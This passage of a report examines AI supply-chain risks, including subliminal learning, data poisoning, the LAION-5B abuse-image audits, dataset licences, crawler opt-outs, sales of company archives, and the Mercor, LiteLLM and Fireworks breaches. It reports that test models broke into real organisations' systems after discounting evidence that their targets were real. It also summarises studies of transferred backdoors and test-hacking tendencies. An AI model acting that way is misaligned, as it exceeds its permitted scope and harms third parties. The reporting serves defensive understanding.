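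Other teams reproduced the effect in 2026, but they disagree about how strictly it requires the teacher and student to share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and the researchers trained two students on them. The student from the same Qwen base model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named it in only a few percent, but before training it hadn't named it once in 1,000 answers. The researchers ran each setting once, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap. For number sequences, a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary.

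It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Several of the replications may have the same weakness. For example, the student models in the steering-vector study were also trained with LoRA.

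According to Nature Asia's summary of the original paper, one limitation is that the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees. *Beyond Owls* (2026) has since transferred a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in a test environment, but reports that success depends heavily on the exact set-up.

In the supply chain, a shared base model affects who could pass a trait to whom. A developer runs a relatively small risk when it buys text written by a competitor's model, and a greater risk when the text comes from a model built on the same base as its own. This could happen inside one company, when an older version of a model writes training material for a newer one, or among the many small companies that adapt the same open model and share datasets. To judge the risk, a developer would need to know which model wrote the data, and few datasets record that.

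### Checking the data, the model and its actions

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then examine the data and the trained model. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. These checks need a record of where each piece of text came from, because a filter can't treat a comment differently once the dataset has merged it with the article.

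Filters can also look for suspicious patterns across a whole dataset. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for captioned images, without knowing in advance how much of the data is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations and kept more of the clean data than some competing methods. But it also removed harmless examples from unpoisoned datasets, and attackers who know how it works may be able to evade it.

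Poisoning that needs only a small, constant number of documents is difficult to filter out. If an attacker places 1,000 documents and needs 250, a filter that removes 70% of them still leaves 300. Subliminal traits are even harder to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a related form of poisoning that can pass between different families of models and survive defences that work on the data, including some that used full knowledge of the attack.

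Researchers are therefore studying the data's effect on a model as well as its content. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, calculated the changes that subliminal data would make to a model's weights during training. These changes correlated with the steering vector that had given the teacher its trait. This correlation could eventually let an auditor detect a hidden trait before anyone trains a model on the data. The result is promising but not yet a working test, and the researchers already knew which trait to look for.

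Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent can do than to rely on clean data, which no developer can guarantee. An agent can run in an isolated environment with few permissions, and software can block risky commands or ask a person to approve them. These controls work whatever the trigger, because the attack succeeds only if the command runs. They don't protect against harm from what a model writes, as with a planted preference for one company's aircraft.

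## Training data of unrecorded origin: LAION-5B and the dataset audits

Harmful material can get into a dataset without an attacker if nobody checks its contents. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5.85 billion images and captions that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its publisher, LAION, is a German non-profit association that makes datasets for AI research.

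### Assembling and checking LAION-5B

LAION found the images through Common Crawl. According to its *Questions, answered*, LAION downloaded each picture and used the CLIP model to score how well it matched its ALT text, the description attached to an image on a web page. It then discarded the pictures and published only their web addresses and descriptions. LAION (2023) also developed its own filters for the collection. Checking every entry by eye was not feasible, since a person viewing one per second would have needed about 185 years.

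In August 2022 someone warned Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, about an entry that seemed to describe paedophilia. A LAION engineer replied the following March that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes this exchange. The AI researcher Alex Champandard also found an image whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation, and alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory.

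In December 2023, Thiel published his findings on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He identified the images by their hashes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can recognise a listed image without viewing it. Thiel found more than 3,000 suspected images and confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). There were probably more, because he checked only a subset of the files and the lists contain only images already reported.

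### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before Stanford published them, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the organisation first so it can act before the news spreads. But LAION had been slow to respond before, taking seven months to answer the August 2022 warning.

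In early 2023, after research by Carlini and colleagues on poisoned web addresses, LAION calculated a hash for each image to stop outsiders from swapping pictures. It later cleaned the dataset by comparing these hashes with about 16 million from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, plus 3,114 from Thiel. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched, without opening any of them.

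The new version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on August 30, 2024, with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters rated probably unsafe. As a result, nobody can pick out the illegal links by comparing the old list with the new one, but anyone with an old copy can clean it by deleting everything missing from the new version.

LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound for live links to files on the lists it used, but not for altered copies or images that nobody had reported. LAION calls it an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. LAION's own figures make that refutation doubtful, because the two organisations' 16 million hashes produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236, almost half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. LAION also matched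 only exact files, so it would have missed resized copies.

### Models that stayed in circulation

LAION could correct its list, but this didn't change models already trained on the images. Developers would have had to retrain them without those images. They also couldn't recall the old versions, because Stable Diffusion's weights were public and anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them.

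Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford had named an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. It remained easy to download until Runway ML removed it in late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. The removal prevented new downloads from that source but did not affect existing copies.

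It is hard to say how much the abuse images contributed to what these models can produce. The confirmed links made up about one entry in 5.8 million. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group still thought the images were probably helping models generate harmful images and compounding the earlier abuse of real victims who appeared several times. Thiel blamed competition for the lack of checking, saying many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market".

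### Missing and wrong licences

Developers usually start with the licence shown on a dataset's hosting site to find out whether they may use the data. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, tested how reliable those labels are. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the group traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. They read the papers and code repositories to find the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared it with the labels on three sites.

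The sites showed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. The auditors found licences for many of these, leaving 570 datasets, or 31% of the total, without one. Another 432 were licensed only for non-commercial or academic use. The table shows how the three sites labelled those 432.

| Site | All datasets shown without a licence | Restricted datasets shown as commercial | Restricted datasets shown without a licence | Restricted datasets shown as restricted |
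|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Mahari and colleagues report that the licence labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These percentages include restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence. A wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one, because a cautious company will avoid a dataset with no licence but has no reason to avoid one marked for commercial use. Hugging Face had the most wrong labels of this kind, with 122 restricted datasets marked for commercial use. Wrong labels usually arose because people mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

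Even a correct label doesn't settle whether a developer may use the data. The auditors recorded the terms the creators stated, but many creators had compiled text that other people wrote. Some datasets also contained output from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using to develop competing models. Lawyers disagree about whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the dataset.

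### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

The Initiative's next study, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined about 14,000 of the web domains behind three large public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It covered the 3,950 domains that contributed the most text and 10,000 chosen at random. The study used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. Most sites use robots.txt to list the crawlers that may not visit and the pages crawlers should avoid, but crawlers can ignore it.

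In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5–7% overall, and from under 3% to 20–33% among the largest sources. The share rose most for news sites, from 3% to nearly 45% of their text. Terms of service, which most crawlers don't read, restricted 45% of C4.

These figures overstate what any one developer lost, since a site counted as restricted even if it barred only one developer. Among C4's largest sources, sites that fully barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. The restrictions also came after the datasets were compiled (C4 dates from April 2019), and changing robots.txt does not remove a site's pages from copies that developers already have.

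Restrictions continued to spread. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites it examined barred Common Crawl's crawler. A much larger survey in October 2026, Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?*, found lower rates, because it included small sites as well as popular ones. It checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share of sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a popularity list were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest.

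Many owners had not made that choice themselves. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from a single template belonging to Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Archived copies suggest Shoptet added the opt-out to its customers' sites between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. On platforms that turned the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95% of sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to turn it on themselves. A developer that relies on these sites can therefore lose access to thousands of them when one company changes a setting.

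The file is also too crude for the choices site owners want to make. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a site that blocks training may also disappear from search results. Some crawlers also get around these blocks. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler.

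European law lets commercial developers copy public web pages for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form, but the limits of this opt-out are still uncertain. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while making a dataset. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled that LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The court also rejected his opt-out because machines couldn't read it, as Preiss (2025) reports in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will rule on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

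### What pirated books cost Anthropic

The most expensive US dispute so far concerned how a developer had obtained its data. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, two online collections of pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that a company may train on books it has bought, but that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for a central library", according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

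Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action, and a second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees, which is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. At trial, damages could have reached $150,000 per work, or $72 billion in total. Buying one copy of each book at $20 instead would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million.

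The settlement covers only books with a standard catalogue number and a timely US copyright registration, which made it possible to identify the owners. Owners of other books can still sue. Owners of listed books can also sue over what Claude writes or anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025. Because the parties settled, no appeal court ruled on Alsup's distinction, and other courts don't have to follow it.

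Anthropic must also destroy the pirated copies. According to jitendra.co, it must do so within 30 days of final judgment. One author asked the court to make Anthropic delete AI models as well, but the judge ruled that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic says it did not train any of its commercially released language models on any part of the two collections. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published a full list of its training data.

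### Selling the records of failed companies

As websites restrict access and lawsuits make piracy expensive, AI developers have turned to private records. Developers need examples of how people do office work to train AI agents, and few exist on the web. A company's archives might contain every step of a job: a support ticket about a failed login, the engineers' discussion of it on Slack, the code change that fixed it and the email that told the customer.

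SimpleClosure, which winds up failed start-ups, opened Asset Hub in April 2026 as a marketplace for their internal records, such as Slack and email archives. Particle.news' *Shuttered Startups Are Selling Slack and Email Archives to Train AI* cites a *Forbes* report that the firm had already handled nearly 100 sales in a year, mostly for $10,000 to $100,000. By October Asset Hub had handled more than 150 sales, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his crypto start-up's code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its files and messages. The data vendor Surge AI buys such records to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. No company has published a test of whether real records train agents better than the alternatives.

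Buyers also approach companies that have not failed. Mercor offered the software company Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社), in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, refused. By August 2026, Protege, a broker of such data, had handled deals worth at least $100 million that year, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

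The seller may have a legal right to the archive, but neither the employees who wrote the messages nor the customers they discussed agreed to their use in training an AI model. Privacy advocates have asked the US Federal Trade Commission for closer oversight because the records could identify individual workers. SimpleClosure says it removes all personally identifiable information. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, wanted that process to be "rock solid" before offering the whole service widely, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

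Removing names is unlikely to anonymise a small company's records. If a start-up had one accountant, anyone who worked there will know who wrote the messages about invoices. Thorough anonymisation would also have to remove job titles, projects and personal remarks, and with them some of the context that makes the records useful. Employees have little chance to object later, because they may never learn who bought the archive.

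The largest known sale was of internal data from Spirit Airlines, which went bankrupt. Google won the auction in August 2026 with a bid of $10 million. The package included 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 176,000 employee records, which works out to less than two cents per email or message. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds.

According to *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据 聊天记录也能成为值钱资产* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), Google promised that a third party would remove all personal information before the handover and that Google would not try to identify anyone. The sale still needed a federal judge's approval at the time and was not expected to include customer data. Mercor, the other bidder, had offered to raise its bid from $5.2 million to $7 million if it could have the raw records and remove the personal information itself.

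## One contractor, several rival customers: the Mercor breach

Mercor, a data vendor, holds confidential material from several competing AI developers. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor after tampering with LiteLLM, a free software tool that Mercor and thousands of other companies used.

### What Mercor sells

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now sells training data and tests of AI models. It recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers for this work. Its main customers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, also lists Meta as a customer at the time of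 the breach.

Competing developers draw much of their raw text from the same public sources, so their orders from data vendors reveal more about how their methods differ. A vendor must know the subject, the kind of task and what counts as a good answer to recruit the right people and check their work. Suppose a developer orders 5,000 problems in corporate tax, each with a checklist for grading the answer. A competitor who saw the order would learn that the developer thinks its model is weak at tax, how it turns expert judgement into a score and roughly how much effort it is putting into improving. The competitor could then place the same order with the same vendor.

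Mercor presents its range of customers as an advantage. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that AI developers and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He was describing general know-how, but this may be hard to separate from customers' secrets when one specialist works on several projects.

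### How the hackers got in

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language models through a single interface. It had nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Because the tool connects to so many AI services, the computers that run it often hold valuable passwords and access keys.

The attack probably began with another free tool, a security scanner called Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers ran in their automated build process. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* reports that hackers had compromised Trivy and extracted access tokens, and that LiteLLM suspected this was how they got in. The hackers, a group known as TeamPCP, then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software.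 Both were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The malicious code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to the attackers.

Taking down the bad versions of LiteLLM did not protect companies whose keys had already been stolen. An investigation by the security firm Wiz, summarised in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), found that TeamPCP tested stolen cloud keys automatically and began exploring victims' accounts within 24 hours. In Mercor's case, the intruders reportedly used a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that gives staff remote access to a company's internal network. If so, that one credential was enough to let an outsider in, so Mercor's own controls were weak as well as LiteLLM's.

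### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor confirmed on March 31 that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It was the first to say so publicly. It said it had contained the incident and that outside experts were investigating, but it did not answer Fortune's questions about what the hackers had taken.

Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Hartman lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports. The group published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, but security researchers believed the group had begun working with TeamPCP.

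About three-quarters of the claimed material, by volume, concerned the people Mercor recruits, and a class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people. But volume is a poor measure of what the developers lost, because the instructions for an entire training project might fit in a few megabytes.

It is uncertain whether the hackers obtained any developer's training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), citing *Wired*, says only that they may have. An extortion group has reason to exaggerate what it holds, and Mercor and its customers have little reason to confirm a loss. The published samples don't show whether training methods leaked, though project details could easily appear in Slack messages and support tickets.

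### How the customers responded

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its proprietary datasets had leaked, and said the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach while ChatGPT parent OpenAI*. Anthropic also opened an investigation. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Mercor customers, but Meta had not returned.

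Meta may have found it easier to suspend its work with Mercor because it owned a large stake in Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors. The suspension kept new material out of Mercor's systems, but it couldn't recover anything the hackers had already copied.

The leak was a correlated failure, since one intrusion put several competitors' secrets at risk at once. The weaknesses were at Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor, so better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented it. The developers were responsible for deciding how much to tell a vendor that also worked for their rivals.

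### Revenue before and after the breach

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of this came from companies that develop AI models. If a few of them bought less or did more of the work themselves, Mercor could lose much of its business. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, so a fall in orders would quickly reduce their income too.

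Mercor kept growing after the breach. In early July Foody said that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier, according to 中财网's *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026). Those four months began just before the breach and include the months after Meta left. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2 billion means about $167 million in the latest month, compared with an average of $102 million a month for the half-year. In November Mercor raised $750 million from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025.

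This growth suggests that the remaining customers needed Mercor's specialists enough to accept the risk. They may also have concluded from their investigations that they had lost little, or their demand for training data may have grown so fast that it outweighed their security concerns. Any of these explanations would fit the revenue figures. Within months, Mercor had more than made up for the loss of a very large customer, so the breach cost it less business than one might expect.

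Mercor wants to depend less on AI developers, which currently provide nearly all of its revenue. It told investors that AI developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large businesses. Mercor made this forecast while raising money, and meeting it would require sales to other customers to grow much faster than sales to AI developers.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

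LiteLLM paused its releases for six days after the March attack. An audit led by the security firm Mandiant compared earlier releases with the original source code and found no others that the hackers had altered. But on October 21, 2026, an attacker published another malicious version. LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces the second attack to a mistake made two months after the first.

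On May 27 someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but it never cancelled the master key, which anyone could have copied while the file was public. An attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days later.

The experimental tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, which gave the attacker control of all the company's code. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious source. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off.

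As another safeguard, LiteLLM normally has an engineer start each release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could publish updates more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used them to publish the release. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it mainly made the attack harder to notice.

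The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen by 13:23, after about an hour and 43 minutes, more than twice as long as in March. Copies on Docker, a second distribution service, took until 14:20 to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. This doesn't measure the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. At the rate reported in the spring, programmers would have downloaded LiteLLM about 225,000 times in an hour and 43 minutes. If October's rate was similar, nearly four-fifths of the downloads in that time were of other versions, probably because many companies specify an older version instead of automatically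 taking the newest. This simple precaution would have protected them, though it also delays security fixes.

Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could access. Criminals resell such access and leave the account holder with the bill, a practice known as LLMjacking. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. The attack exposed many users to the same theft at once, but it isn't known how many suffered losses.

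LiteLLM had not fully learned from the March attack, which showed how much damage stolen credentials can do. It kept a key in use for almost five months although it knew the key was exposed, and it gave an experimental tool far more access than the tool needed. Some of its release controls did work in October, and it published a frank account within two days.

### Irregular and the escaped security tests

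A shared supplier can also cause trouble without being breached. In 2026, several developers' models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor, Irregular (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains four cases involving Anthropic's own models. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, because they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. So the test environment's isolation failed, and so did the restraint that Anthropic had tried to train into its models. Vendors can fix the isolation for all their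 customers, but each developer has to fix its own models' restraint.

The failures were correlated if Irregular used the same faulty set-up for all three developers, but the evidence for that is weak, since sharing a vendor doesn't prove that the incidents had the same cause. The risk also falls on different parties than in Mercor's case. A data vendor's failure may expose its customers' secrets, whereas a failure to isolate a hacking test can harm organisations unconnected to the developer or the vendor.

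### Fireworks AI: one host, three breach notices

Fireworks AI runs openly available models on its own computers and helps customers train them. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that it has more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, the company discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached secrets, such as access keys, that some customers had stored with Fireworks for testing models.

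A second breach came through one of Fireworks' suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. Hackers compromised the company on October 23 and used it the next day to reach those machines and more customer data. By November 9 Fireworks had reported the theft of billing information and, for a small number of customers, datasets and unfinished model weights. It blamed a criminal group engaged in LLMjacking. It has not said how the intruder first obtained its credentials.

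Uber, the code-editor company Cursor and the workplace-software company Notion each traced its breach to Fireworks. The Uber figures come from Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026), the Cursor figures from Cursor's own notice and CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), and the Notion figures from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

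| Customer | Data exposed | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's licence records and personal details | More than 149,000 people |
| Cursor | Records of coding sessions, some containing access keys | Sessions of fewer than 0.05% of users; at most 5,000 users exposed to a malicious extension |
| Notion | Conversations with Notion's AI assistant | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that on October 7 the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read the licence records in a cloud storage area Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off. Fireworks had discovered the misuse on October 6 but did not notify Uber until October 9. An immediate warning might have given Uber time to cut the connection. The failure began with Fireworks' credentials, but Uber's own monitoring should have been a second safeguard.

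Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of past coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The key gave read-only access, but Cursor had not removed all the access keys from the sessions, and the intruder used some of them to enter other Cursor systems. There the intruder found a credential for the marketplace where Cursor's users download extensions.

On October 29 the intruder replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy, which stayed up for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says the copy tried to give the attacker remote access to users' computers. This failed on most machines because the code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attack did not compromise Anthropic's systems, but the attacker used Anthropic's name to reach people who trusted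 its software. Fireworks lost the first key, but the leak of old files led to an attack on Cursor's users because Cursor had failed to clean its records.

Fireworks first told Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on November 4. Two days later, Fireworks warned that real customer data might also have leaked. Most of the conversations had no label showing who wrote them, but Notion still advised affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat. The published accounts point to failures at Fireworks or its cloud supplier, not at Notion.

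The three breaches shared a supplier, though David notes that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all of them. Fireworks was not a chokepoint, because other companies can host the same open models. Cursor and Notion both moved their models off it within weeks, but by then the data had already been copied.

Fireworks says it has no evidence that the intruders obtained customers' prompts or the models' answers, neither of which it keeps by default. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the company nevertheless suspended self-service dataset uploads and downloads. A host's promise not to keep prompts, even one a customer can test, does not cover datasets and access keys the customer has chosen to store there.

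## When a supplier or customer is bought by a rival: Scale AI and Windsurf

In June 2025, Google and other customers turned away from the data vendor Scale AI because Meta was buying 49% of it. The same month, Anthropic restricted the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, a purchase that OpenAI never completed. Scale AI and Windsurf lost these important business partners without any theft, whereas Meta stopped working with Mercor, and Notion with Fireworks, after hackers had stolen data.

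### What Meta bought

Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale in 2016, and its customers came to include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. On June 8, 2025, Bloomberg broke the news that Meta was negotiating to invest in Scale (Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025, *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion*). Four days later, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, which valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly double its previous valuation. Early reports put the payment closer to $15 billion, and Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, gives it as $14.35 billion.

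Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale passed Meta's money on to its existing shareholders, who kept part of the company. Wang left to lead a new Meta laboratory working on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) but stayed on Scale's board. About ten Scale employees went with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Meta also agreed to buy more of Scale's data.

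The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose a 49% stake to avoid the regulatory risks of buying the whole company.

### How Scale's customers reacted

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, according to Verdict, or 17% of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. By June 14, six days after the first report of the talks, Google was planning to leave and had spoken to Scale's competitors, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

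OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, first said the company would keep working with Scale. She argued that acquisitions were going to happen and that companies would slow innovation "if we ice each other out" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had its own reason to take this view, since it was trying to buy Windsurf, which Anthropic had just cut off. Within days, however, OpenAI was phasing out that work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data, which would make Meta's stake at most part of the reason.

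Scale's competitors gained from this. Some reported an influx of enquiries from developers looking for "neutral" partners, according to *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*. How the work was divided isn't public, but Mercor, whose customers now include both Google and OpenAI, probably gained some of it.

In July Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors. According to Outlook Business, Droege told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly and created "too many layers", but also cited shifts in demand. The cuts came a month after the deal and fell on the data-labelling business, so the loss of customers very likely contributed.

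### Why a minority stake was enough

What Meta might learn was a greater risk to Scale's customers than Meta's voting control of Scale would have been. Until June 2025, Wang ran Scale, which received detailed orders from Meta's competitors. He then took charge of Meta's effort to catch up with them. Even if he kept every confidentiality agreement, he would remember which kinds of data those competitors thought worth buying. Meta could have gained much of that knowledge by hiring him without buying any shares.

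The stake made matters worse for Meta's competitors, because their payments to Scale now added to the value of Meta's investment. They also had to wonder whether Meta would get better service. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* lists priority access to Scale's data operations among the things Meta gained. Droege denied this on July 1: "There's no preferential access that they have to anything" (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

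A customer could reasonably leave even if it thought a leak was unlikely. Suppose moving to another vendor would cost the customer $20 million in delays and extra work, and a leak of its plans would cost $1 billion. Leaving makes sense once the chance of a leak exceeds 20/1,000, or 2%. If moving cost only $5 million, a chance above 0.5% would be enough. A data vendor with many competitors can therefore lose customers over a small suspicion, while a chipmaker with no close competitor would probably keep them.

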